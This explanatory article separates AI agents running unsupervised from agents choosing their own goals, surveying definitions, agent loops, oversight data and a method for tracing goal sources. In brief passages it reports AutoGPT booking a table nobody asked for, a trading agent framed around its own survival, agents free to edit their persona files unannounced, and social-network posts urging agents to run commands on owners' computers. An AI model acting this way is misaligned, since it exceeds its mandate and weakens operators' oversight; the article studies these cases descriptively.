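# Running without supervision versus choosing one's own goals in AI agent demonstrations

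## Two meanings of "autonomous"

In artificial intelligence, "autonomous" can mean either that a system works for hours or days without human intervention or that it chooses its own goals. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a program that has run alone for a week can look as if it has goals of its own, and because researchers have used the same word for both since at least the mid-1990s.

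### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it can only answer what someone types. An AI agent is a language model that runs repeatedly with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so it can act as well as answer questions. The harness is the software around the model that calls it again after each step, runs the tools and stores the model's notes. The operator is the person or organisation that configures an agent and starts it. Operators usually write much of this configuration in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the harness places before everything else the model reads.

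Suppose an operator writes in the system prompt that the agent is to run a small online shop at a profit, starts it on Monday and comes back on Friday. Making a profit is the standing objective, the most general aim in force during the run. Over the week the agent picks suppliers, sets prices and decides to sell lamps rather than umbrellas. These are subgoals, aims it adopts as means to another aim. By Friday the agent may have made hundreds of such decisions without being told what to choose, but the operator chose the standing objective.

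### Two scales

An agent operates unsupervised when it runs through many steps without a person approving, correcting or prompting it. Supervision comes in degrees. A programmer may approve every command a coding agent issues, or only those that delete files or spend money. Another may check on the agent once a day, or read the log after the run ends. People who watch an agent on a live feed but cannot intervene are not supervising it.

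A self-chosen goal is an aim that the agent adopts, that no person stated, and that is not merely a step towards a stated aim. The last condition matters most. Selling lamps doesn't meet it, because the shop agent sells them to make the profit it was asked to make. If the agent let the business lapse and started compiling a dictionary of an extinct language, for no reason connected with money, compiling the dictionary would be a self-chosen goal.

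This scale also has degrees, since people state aims more or less fully. An operator who writes "sell these forty lamps at this price" leaves almost nothing open, and one who writes "make a profit" leaves open only the means. An operator who writes "do something worthwhile" supplies a direction, and the agent supplies most of the content. At the far end, the operator states no aim and the agent adopts one. The definition does not settle whether such an aim would be the agent's own in a philosopher's sense.

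Many everyday cases rank high on one scale and low on the other. A backup script may copy a company's files every night for years, long after the person who wrote it has left, but it chooses none of its goals. An apprentice cabinetmaker may choose what to build while the master approves every drawing and cut. Together, the two scales form a grid with four positions.

| | Someone else sets the goal | The agent chooses the goal |
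| --- | --- | --- |
| A person checks the steps | Supervised, given goal: a trainee enters invoices from a list and a manager checks each one | Supervised, self-chosen goal: an apprentice picks the project and the master approves each cut |
| No person checks the steps | Unsupervised, given goal: a backup script runs every night | Unsupervised, self-chosen goal: an amateur astronomer works alone and decides each evening what to observe |

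The grid is coarse, since real systems fall somewhere along each side of it, but it shows why evidence about one scale is poor evidence about the other. If the shop agent runs for two weeks instead of one, it will probably adopt about twice as many subgoals, but its standing objective will still be the same sentence in the system prompt.

### An old ambiguity

Computer scientists were arguing about the word long before language models could use tools. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions of an agent from people in the field. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab had defined autonomous agents as systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment and in this way "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Under this definition, the agent acts autonomously, but its designer sets the goals. A definition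 by Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, who worked at Apple, supports both meanings. They called an agent a persistent piece of software "dedicated to a specific purpose", but also wrote that agents have "their own agendas".

In Franklin and Graesser's own proposal, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it keeps sensing and changing "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. Their explanation suggests that the agent need not choose its own goals, although the definition sounds as if it does when read next to Maes's. They wrote that an agenda may consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals "designed in by some other agent", as in software.

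Their test cases confirm the weaker reading. A thermostat qualifies as an autonomous agent. A payroll program does not, because its output normally has no effect on what it senses later, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Who set the program's goal is not a factor. Sumpy, a program that moved through a Unix file system compressing files, backing them up and going to sleep when the machine was busy, qualifies easily. It resembles the backup script in the grid but is more elaborate. Sumpy's agenda counted as its "own" mainly because nobody had to supply the program's input or use its output.

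Other researchers took Franklin and Graesser's phrase "own agenda" in the stronger sense. In *Autonomy*, a short paper from a few years later, Luck and d'Inverno cited it to support their argument that autonomous agents are those that generate their own goals. But the phrase gives them little support as Franklin and Graesser explain it, because an agenda that a programmer wrote also counts as the agent's own.

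Both conceptions appear in a chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*. The first defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention, so an agent that depends heavily on others has little of it. Research on "adjustable autonomy" used this conception. Engineers wanted to be able to increase or reduce a software agent's freedom to act, much as an employer gives a new employee more latitude as trust grows. The chapter describes a scheme by Barber and Martin that bases autonomy on an agent's share in making decisions. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less as the number of parties grows, and one with no say is "command driven".

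In the second sense, autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals, and depending on others does not reduce it. A person who cannot finish a paper without a co-author has still decided to write it. Luck and colleagues called this the strong view of autonomy and independence the weak one. They treated the ability as absolute, something an agent either has or lacks, although they set aside in a parenthesis the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees. They also accepted independence as a practical approximation of autonomy because engineers can measure it. That may be adequate for many engineering purposes, but it is a bad approximation for working out whose goal an agent is pursuing, since the backup script is highly independent without having a goal of its own and the apprentice has a goal despite having little independence.

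Luck and d'Inverno attribute a related distinction, between "automatic" and "autonomous", to the robotics researcher Luc Steels. He held that an autonomous system must be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard, traditional AI systems and most robots were only automatic, because they remained under their designers' control.

### Castelfranchi: autonomous from whom, and about what

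In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) treated autonomy as a relation between an agent and what it is autonomous from. He described two types: autonomy from the environment, which an agent has when stimuli do not simply trigger its behaviour, and social autonomy, which is autonomy from other agents. He divided social autonomy into executive and motivational autonomy. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) added that an agent is autonomous from another with regard to a particular resource or goal, and is otherwise dependent. On this account, the question of whether an agent is autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies from whom and with regard to what. The shop agent, for example, is autonomous from its operator with regard to pricing but not profit.

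Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguished three kinds of autonomy in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, presented at a symposium on adjustable autonomy at Stanford in March 1999. An agent with executive autonomy carries out a plan that someone else has specified completely. An agent with planning autonomy works out its own plan for a goal that someone has delegated to it, and an agent with goal autonomy may have or find goals. They then set goal autonomy aside and graded the rest. They wrote that a contractor is more autonomous of its client the less fully the client specifies the task, the more decisions the client delegates and the more checking the client gives up. A client can keep the checking, leave it to the contractor, pass it to a third party or drop it. These gradings describe how much freedom an agent has while working for someone else,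 so an agent could rank highest on all of them and still have no goal that its client did not give it.

Their paper also describes a case between given and self-chosen goals. In what they called hyper-critical help, the contractor serves an interest that the client had overlooked, without carrying out the delegated plan or fully achieving the delegated result. For example, the shop agent might close the shop on Wednesday because it judges that the operator cannot afford the losses. Closing is hardly a step towards running the shop at a profit, and the operator never stated the aim of avoiding those losses, but the agent adopted it on the operator's behalf. The agent's goal is therefore much more self-chosen than selling lamps, though much less so than the dictionary.

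### Luck and d'Inverno: goals and motivations

The fullest attempt in this literature to build goal generation into a definition came from Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They used Z, a specification language based on set theory, to define a hierarchy in which each level adds one ingredient to the level below:

- An object has attributes, which are perceivable features, and a set of actions of which it is capable.
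- An agent is an object with at least one goal (goals ≠ ∅), where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation (motivations ≠ ∅).

Agency requires very little. A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves the drinker's goal, and it becomes an object again when nobody is using it. A robot that rivets panels is also an agent, even if its goal is only implicit in its hardware.

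Such agents get their goals from other agents, but if every agent did so, no goal would ever have started. Luck and d'Inverno stopped this regress by introducing motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that affects how the agent pursues them. Unlike a goal, it does not describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

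In the later chapter, Luck and colleagues outline the mechanism. Each motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a real number for its strength, and b records whether that strength is fixed or variable. Hunger, for instance, grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. A motivation directs the agent's behavior when its strength passes a threshold or is the highest at that moment. The agent then either acts on a goal it already has or retrieves one from a repository of known goals, preferring those that best serve its motivations. "Generating" a goal can therefore mean choosing one that already exists.

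Luck and d'Inverno illustrated the top level with a factory robot that has three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally the robot generates goals of attaching tyres. When its battery runs low, it drops the tyre and generates the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it generates the goal of pausing. They counted the robot as autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

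However, an engineer decided that achievement for this robot would mean attaching tyres. The robot has no self-chosen goals under the definition given earlier, because attaching a tyre and recharging are both steps towards an aim that the engineer wrote down. In their short paper on autonomy, Luck and d'Inverno noted that nobody can, by definition, control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but that a designer can build in motivations that constrain and guide it from within. The hierarchy therefore shows where in a machine goals arise, but not who put the motivations there.

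Huber, another contributor to the Stanford symposium, made this complaint directly in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*. He objected that Luck and d'Inverno's definition would count an agent as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations, which he found "completely antithetical to the idea of autonomy". He raised the same objection against Covrigaru and Lindsay, who asked for several top-level goals and freedom to choose between them, and said explicitly that it did not matter whether the goals came from inside or outside.

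Huber instead measured autonomy by counting layers. He worked with programs that keep explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions (the "BDI" of his title), and for each list he counted the layers of reasoning and representation that an outside influence must pass through, by the shortest route, to change it. Zero means that outsiders have a direct path in. Infinity means that nothing outside can affect the agent at all, which he thought would probably describe a "completely sociopathic agent". The count improves on all-or-nothing autonomy by treating the origin of goals as a matter of degree, but it measures how well an agent's goals resist outside influence while it runs, and a goal can be highly resistant even if the program's author set it at the start. Huber's own system, JAM, read its initial goals from a text file at launch, much as the shop agent takes its objective from a system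 prompt.

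## How an agent keeps running without a person

Huber's JAM read its goals from a text file once, at launch. A language model retains nothing between calls, so it needs the text of its goal again at every step. Any continuity an agent has over an hour or a week comes from text that the harness stores and sends back to the model.

### One cycle

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run much the same one:

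1. A trigger starts the cycle. It may be a message from a person, a timer or an incoming email.
2. The harness assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. It contains the standing instructions, a list of tools, any stored notes and the message that set off the cycle.
3. The model writes either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format such as "run this command in this folder".
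4. If the model wrote a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which again writes a message or a tool call.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the model writes a message with no tool call. Everything from the trigger to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The model only writes text, and the harness does any deleting, buying or sending. An operator who wants a person to check an action can therefore program the harness to wait at step 4.

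A turn ends when the model writes its message to the user, whether or not the work is done. The message may be a report of success or a question. If it is a question and nobody is there to answer, the agent waits indefinitely.

### From one cycle to several days

Nicholas Carlini ran into this problem when he set a team of agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. In a post for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he wrote that Claude may solve part of a long problem but will eventually stop and wait for input. He therefore put a second loop around the first to start a new session on the same task whenever one ended. According to InfoQ (2026), the agents ran roughly 2,000 sessions without human intervention and cost about $20,000. A harness can also keep a model working by automatically replying "continue" to its closing message.

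Timers do a similar job for work that comes in small amounts. The harness might start the agent every half hour to check for new email or a failed server, and the agent stops again if it finds nothing. Programmers often call this a heartbeat.

Long runs also need memory, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Other harnesses drop the conversation and start afresh from files. InfoQ (2026), in a report on another Anthropic harness, quoted a developer who wrote that "every new context window is amnesia" and credited the harness's success to a written list of features, required tests, progress saved in small steps and a script that starts each session with a working program. Osmani estimated in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer could build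 a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one data file.

Shortening a conversation can remove details the agent needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to predict which details those will be, so the hosted agent service it describes keeps a complete log outside the context window for the harness to consult. Codex keeps its standing instructions separate from the conversation that the harness shortens, so an objective written in those instructions comes back in full every time. An aim the agent adopted partway through the run survives only if the summary or notes mention it.

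The basic pattern dates from at least 2023, when Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, the computer science student Clayton O'Dell described asking AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. The program wrote a to-do list, searched the web, and changed its own code when a search failed. It would keep going until it finished, ran out of money for GPT-4 or was told to stop. Its "continuous mode" came with a warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

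AutoGPT also booked a table, which O'Dell had not asked for. A similar program, AgentGPT, answered the same request with a list of restaurants and a booking website. AutoGPT's booking was a subgoal rather than a self-chosen goal, because it was a fairly obvious next step towards dinner in Lyon.

### The same loop with two objectives

Suppose an operator runs two copies of one agent with the same timer, tools and budget. Their system prompts differ only in one sentence, which is "Sell snacks from the office vending machine" for one copy and "Do what you like" for the other. Their ninth day might go as follows.

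| What happens | "Sell snacks" | "Do what you like" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 8:00 the timer fires, and the harness sends the system prompt and the notes | Notes: crisps sold out, compare suppliers | Notes: 40 Irish mosses described, continue |
| The model writes a tool call | Search for wholesale crisp prices | Search for a survey of Irish mosses |
| The harness returns the result and calls the model again | Three price lists | A list of species |
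| The model writes another tool call | Order 60 packets from the cheapest supplier | Add five entries to the moss file |
| The model writes a closing message, and the harness saves it for the next day | Delivery due Thursday | 45 mosses described |

Someone who saw only the left-hand column could not tell which agent was which. Either agent could run for another year if the operator kept paying. The length of a run depends on the timer, the notes and the budget, so it doesn't show who chose the goal. Finding out who chose crisps or mosses requires reading the model's input text, starting with the system prompt.

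Researchers have run agents in loops both with and without an assigned task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models in a system prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The harness called the model again as soon as it finished a response, passed its closing message forward as a private note, and kept a database of memories between cycles. Every run stopped after ten cycles. Carlini assigned his agents to work on a compiler, and they went through about 2,000 sessions. Cycles and sessions are different units, but the run with the assigned goal was clearly much longer.

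### Where people still come in

Even when nobody is watching a run, people often take part at certain points, most visibly by approving actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests, many of them probably by reflex. On 14 August 2026, the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

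Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Each saw one obviously dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The company's usage data are more relevant to goals, as they show that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, even though they left most individual actions to the agent.

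Someone also has to pay for the agent to keep running. O'Dell spent less than 20 cents on AutoGPT and Carlini's project cost about $20,000, and in both cases a person decided how much the task was worth. Products may also impose limits. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an unofficial newsletter, reported that recurring tasks in Claude Code expire after three days, so that a forgotten loop does not keep costing money.

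An agent may be able to write to its operator, and the replies become part of what the model reads. Szeider's operator answered only when an agent wrote first, but some models wrote often. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged more than eight messages in ten cycles. When one agent asked what winning would mean in their exchange, the operator replied that it could not be an infinite game, "since I'm mortal". The agent then took up finitude as a theme, which no one had assigned but the operator's reply had helped suggest.

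Breakdowns can also require a person. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, a session was lost if its container (the isolated environment it ran in) failed, and engineers had to investigate sessions that got stuck. The later version keeps the log outside the container, so a new harness can read it and resume from the last recorded event without a person's help. The fact that a demonstration ran for a month therefore does not by itself show how many repairs were needed.

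### How errors add up

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* succeed is *p*ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that all succeed is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. At 99.9% reliability, the chance for 100 steps rises to about 90%.

Catching errors has much the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose a check detects nine errors in ten and the agent repeats each failed step. Uncorrected errors then fall from 1% of steps to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one is again about 90%. Such checks are easy for coding agents. Anthropic, for example, lets users set Claude Code to run a project's tests automatically after every change. Where no such test exists, a second model can act as a grader. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude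 SF 2026 recap* (2026) describes a grader that works in a separate context window and sends the agent back to revise until the result is good enough. The company reported a gain of up to 10 percentage points on the hardest problems in its internal benchmarks, which is useful but far from enough to eliminate errors.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. A false statement in a notes file can mislead the agent on every later day, which makes the outcome worse than the formula gives. But many slips are harmless or easy to notice, as when AutoGPT tried another search engine after the first gave poor results.

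To correct its errors, an agent also needs a standard for what counts as an error. A compiler can be checked by whether it translates test programs correctly, and Carlini put much of his effort into writing tests that would keep the agents on track without oversight. An agent told to "do what you like" has no such test. Long, productive unsupervised runs should therefore be easiest to achieve when a person has specified the goal in detail.

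### Levels of unsupervised operation

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back decades, to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also mentions the levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE defined for cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are based on the role left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who wrote that paper, illustrated every level with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Their "operator" is a user who directs the work step by step, not whoever set the agent up.

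| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and does the research, calling on the agent for summaries or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on important actions |
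| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent ranks low if its developer makes it ask before every action, while a simple program that does calculations in the background all day ranks high. By this standard, a developer can build a level 5 agent today by leaving out every control except the off-switch, although it may not do its job well. This makes it hard to accept the statement in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), taken from a 2025 source, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

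They also proposed a way to measure the level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator lets a user approve actions, then give advice, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it passes.

The scale by Feng and colleagues doesn't address who chooses the goals. It defines a user as whoever, human or AI, "issues an initial request", so at every level someone other than the agent supplies the goal. The scale has no level for an agent that starts a project nobody requested. Levels of driving automation have the same gap, since even a car that needs no driver goes to an address that a passenger enters. A scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, is a partial exception. At its middle level, people and AI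 coordinate goals as well as tasks, but its top level is labeled "Fully autonomous AI" with no indication of who sets the goals.

### What usage data measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much independence agents have in ordinary use. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explained part of the increase.

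These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude scheduled and scripted runs, which are probably the longest. Clock time is an awkward measure because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. It also differs from a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person.

The study found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. That is probably an overestimate, because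 the model that classified the calls sometimes marked them as having human involvement when there was none.

Claude also scored these tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10. The scores reflect how closely an agent was following explicit instructions at a given moment, not where its standing objective came from. The groups of actions with high scores included routine system checks (8.0), cryptocurrency trading for profit (7.7) and meeting reminders (7.6), and someone had very likely assigned each of these jobs. The study's informal definition of autonomy seems to cover goals as well, since it says a highly autonomous agent "makes its own decisions about what to do and how to do it".

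In the follow-up study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The two kinds of independence were somewhat related. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user kept control of execution. The researchers counted choosing an approach as planning, so Claude's 30% share includes subgoals as well as any larger aims, and the study does not report the two separately.

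## Where an agent's goals come from and how to trace them

To separate an agent's larger aims from its subgoals, we need to know what text the model had been given when it adopted them. A language model's output depends on its prompt and its training, so any aim it adopts comes from one or, more often, both. The prompt may contain text by half a dozen authors, sometimes including the agent itself.

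### The sources

The system prompt is the obvious place to look for an agent's goals. Many agents also have a persona file, a text file describing who the agent is and what it cares about. Other sources are easier to overlook.

| Source | Who wrote it | How an experimenter can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The operator | Reword or remove the objective |
| Persona file | The operator, the harness's developers or the agent | Swap it for another file or a blank one |
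| User requests | The user | Withhold or replace them |
| Text the harness inserts | The harness's developers | Edit the wake-up message or the tool descriptions |
| Training | The model's developer, mostly from other people's text | Use a different model |
| Environment and other people's messages | Anyone | Change the accounts, websites and messages within reach |
| Earlier notes | The agent | Start the agent with empty notes |

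An environment can suggest a goal without containing any instructions. An agent with a funded trading account and nothing else to work with will probably trade. A message can also suggest a goal by accident. Szeider's operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent took up finitude as a theme.

Strangers may also plant instructions on purpose. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), security researchers at 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and it labelled 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The researchers warned that the manipulative category, by far the largest, may be too broad. Only 1.48% of the posts were explicitly malicious, such as those urging agents to run commands on their owners' computers. That figure is the better guide to how often an agent on the site met a planted instruction.

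Notes need particular care because they hide the older sources of a goal. The moss-cataloguing agent in the earlier example read "40 Irish mosses described, continue" on its ninth morning. The note fully explains why the agent continued with mosses that day, but not why it started. To learn that, someone has to go back to the first entry and look at what else was in the prompt at the time.

### The files of an OpenClaw agent

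OpenClaw, a free harness that appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, makes many of these sources easy to inspect because it keeps them as plain text in one folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files. SOUL.md describes the persona, AGENTS.md holds operating rules, and MEMORY.md holds the long-term notes the agent has decided to keep. There is also a separate log for each day. The harness loads SOUL.md and AGENTS.md in every session, but the developers recommend loading MEMORY.md only in private sessions with the user. An agent may therefore pursue an aim from its notes in one conversation but not in another.

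An OpenClaw agent has a persona even if its owner edits nothing. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The developers also ask the agent to have opinions and to look for answers itself before asking questions.

HEARTBEAT.md was a checklist for the agent to work through whenever a timer woke it. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, the default file contained only comments, and the harness did not call the model unless the owner added a task. OpenClaw has since dropped the file. Its *Retired HEARTBEAT.md workspace file* says the harness now keeps these instructions in a database. The harness also writes some of the prompt itself, and OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes passages on the date and time, updating the software and responding to heartbeats.

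The defaults matter when people describe what an agent did without being told to. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how the agents set up their own email, repaired it at 3 AM and kept detailed journals. The lab describes its approach as giving an agent a workspace, not instructions, to "see what it builds".

But OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md contains plenty of instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reprints the April 2026 version, in which the developers tell the agent to write down anything it wants to remember, document its mistakes and check for urgent email a few times a day. If the lab's agents had a similar file, their journals and at least some of their interest in email came from OpenClaw's developers. The agents do seem to have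 chosen the means, including Hydroxide, the program that connected them to their email provider. An email account is also an instrumental goal, a subgoal useful for many final aims, so we can't infer much about an agent's final aims from its wish for one.

### Levels of goals

Projects, which may last for days, come below the standing objective, followed by tasks and then single steps such as one search. An agent may have complete freedom at these lower levels but none over the standing objective.

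An undated guest post credited to Claude, *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, describes a trading agent with real money and a daily rent charge. If its balance ran out, its designer's software would delete it. The new system prompt called the agent "conscious, autonomous, and mortal" and told it not to wait for permission. In its first cycle, the agent checked its balance, listed its tools, looked at the market, made no trades, and set the timer for its next cycle. The post gives no sums of money or logs, so it is weak evidence of what the agent did, but the quoted prompt shows fairly clearly how the goals were divided between designer and agent.

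OpenClaw's *Standing orders* includes an example in which the agent has much less freedom. Its owner makes it permanently responsible for a weekly status report and specifies the schedule, the five steps to follow and when it must ask for help.

| Level | Trading agent | Report agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing objective | Stay solvent (designer) | Report on the business every week (owner) |
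| Project | Study the market before trading (agent) | Prepare this Friday's report (owner) |
| Task | Check the balance and tools (agent) | Collect the figures and compare them with last week's (owner) |
| Single step | Send a particular query (agent) | Send a particular query (agent) |

Both agents can run for months without supervision. The blog post describes the trading agent as making decisions "in its own interest (survival)", but the agent's designer chose that objective and set up the deletion that made survival matter. The agent chose everything else listed in its column.

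An agent doesn't necessarily have more freedom at each level down from its objective to its routine. Wilson and colleagues gave their agents a HEARTBEAT.md with seven steps for every session on Moltbook. The agents had to read the 25 newest posts, pick three that interested them, comment, and write a post of their own "if inspired". The researchers fixed the objective and the routine but let the agents choose what to talk about, which is the level in between.

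The simplest way to trace a goal is to ask what purpose it served, then ask the same about that purpose, until you find no further purpose. The trading agent checked its balance to assess its position, and it assessed its position to stay solvent. Its designer had written the goal of staying solvent into the prompt, so the trace ends with the designer.

### A test by intervention

Reading a prompt shows which aims people stated, but not which parts of it affected the agent's goals. The agent's own explanation may be a plausible story composed afterwards. A more direct method is to change one possible source of the goals, hold the others fixed, and see whether the goals change. This takes many runs, because model output is usually partly random and two runs from the same prompt can end up with different goals.

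An experimenter would go through these steps:

1. Choose a source and two versions of it, *s* and *s′*.
2. Choose the level at which to compare goals, and write down the categories before looking at any results.
3. Run the agent many times under each version, each time from the same fresh start, so that notes from one run don't reach the next.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know which version each run used to label its goal, judging by what the agent did.
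5. Work out the share of runs that adopted each goal under each version.

The total variation distance puts the difference between the two sets of shares into one number:

D(*s*, *s′*) = ½ Σ |P(*g* | *s*) − P(*g* | *s′*)|

Here P(*g* | *s*) is the probability that the agent adopts goal *g* under version *s*, which the experimenter estimates from the share of runs in which it does so. The sum is over all goals. Halving it corrects for double counting, since a run that moves from one goal to another changes two shares. The result ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two versions have no goal in common. It equals the smallest share of one version's runs that would have to switch goals for its shares to match the other's.

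In an invented example, two system prompts end with "Do what you like", but one begins "You are a shrewd investor" and the other "You are a patient naturalist". Under the first, the agent chooses trading in 18 of 20 runs and starts a field guide to birds in the other two. Under the second, the counts are reversed. The shares differ by |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8 for trading and |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8 for the field guide. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 1.6 / 2 = 0.8.

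A distance of 0.8 shows that the opening sentence had a lot of influence, but not that anyone stated the goal, since neither prompt mentions trading. The word "investor" made trading likely, so the goal falls somewhere between assigned and self-chosen.

The distance depends on the categories. If the two odd runs under the first prompt had written poetry instead of a field guide, the distance would be 0.9. Merging poetry and field guides into one category called "writing" would bring it back to 0.8. An experimenter who picked the categories after seeing the results could raise or lower the distance, which is the reason for the second step in the list.

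Chance also pushes the estimate above zero. If two goals are equally likely and the prompt has no effect, 20 runs per version still give an average distance of about 0.13. With ten equally likely goals, the average is nearly 0.4. To check for this, the experimenter can repeatedly shuffle all 40 results between the two groups at random and recalculate the distance each time. In the invented example, fewer than one in a million shuffles would produce a distance of 0.8 or more.

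### When the distance is close to zero

Suppose instead that under each prompt, 18 of 20 runs choose trading and the other two start the field guide. The distance is 0. Swapping the investor for the naturalist made no difference, so the preference for trading probably comes from something the experimenter held fixed. The agent may have had a trading account and little else to use, or the model's training data may have contained so much about making money that the model tends to start there. The experimenter would next replace the trading account with something like a camera pointed at a bird feeder, and then replace the model.

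A distance near zero can have less interesting explanations, which need to be ruled out. The two prompts may have been too similar to begin with. Two sources may also supply the same goal. If both the system prompt and the notes recommend trading, removing either one alone may change nothing, so each test gives a distance near zero even though the written text is responsible. The effect of the text shows up only when both are removed.

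Once those are ruled out, a near-zero distance points to training or the environment. The test can show that a goal is stable and roughly where it came from, but repeating it won't show whether the goal belongs to the agent, even if no rewording of the prompt changes it. The factory robot that Luck and d'Inverno described would also keep fitting tyres whatever anyone said to it, because an engineer had built that motivation in. A model's developer has similar influence through the choice of training text and of the behaviour to reward, although developers rarely intend each particular goal that results.

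### Agents that edit their own persona

The default SOUL.md ends with a statement to the agent: "This file is yours to evolve." The developers ask the agent to tell the user about any change, but this request does not prevent the agent from editing the file without doing so.

According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, changes to SOUL.md in Hermes, another harness, don't affect a session already in progress, because the harness builds the prompt when a session begins. From the next session on, the model reads the agent's additions in the same place as the owner's text and may be unable to tell them apart.

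The changes an agent makes to its own persona file also have sources, even though rewriting that file looks like the clearest case of an agent choosing its own goals. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* gives users a prompt to paste into a conversation. The prompt tells the agent to rewrite SOUL.md with eight changes, including having strong opinions, deleting any rule that sounds corporate and adding a short passage word for word. An agent that complies has edited its own persona, but a person specified nearly all of the content.

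An agent's goals may also come from another agent. Bau Lab describes an agent named Flux as "born from bot-to-bot interaction" because it took shape in a conversation with Ash, an agent that assists one of the researchers. Tracing Flux's goals back to people therefore takes more steps than usual, because it involves reading what Ash wrote and then what Ash's owner and OpenClaw's developers had written for Ash.

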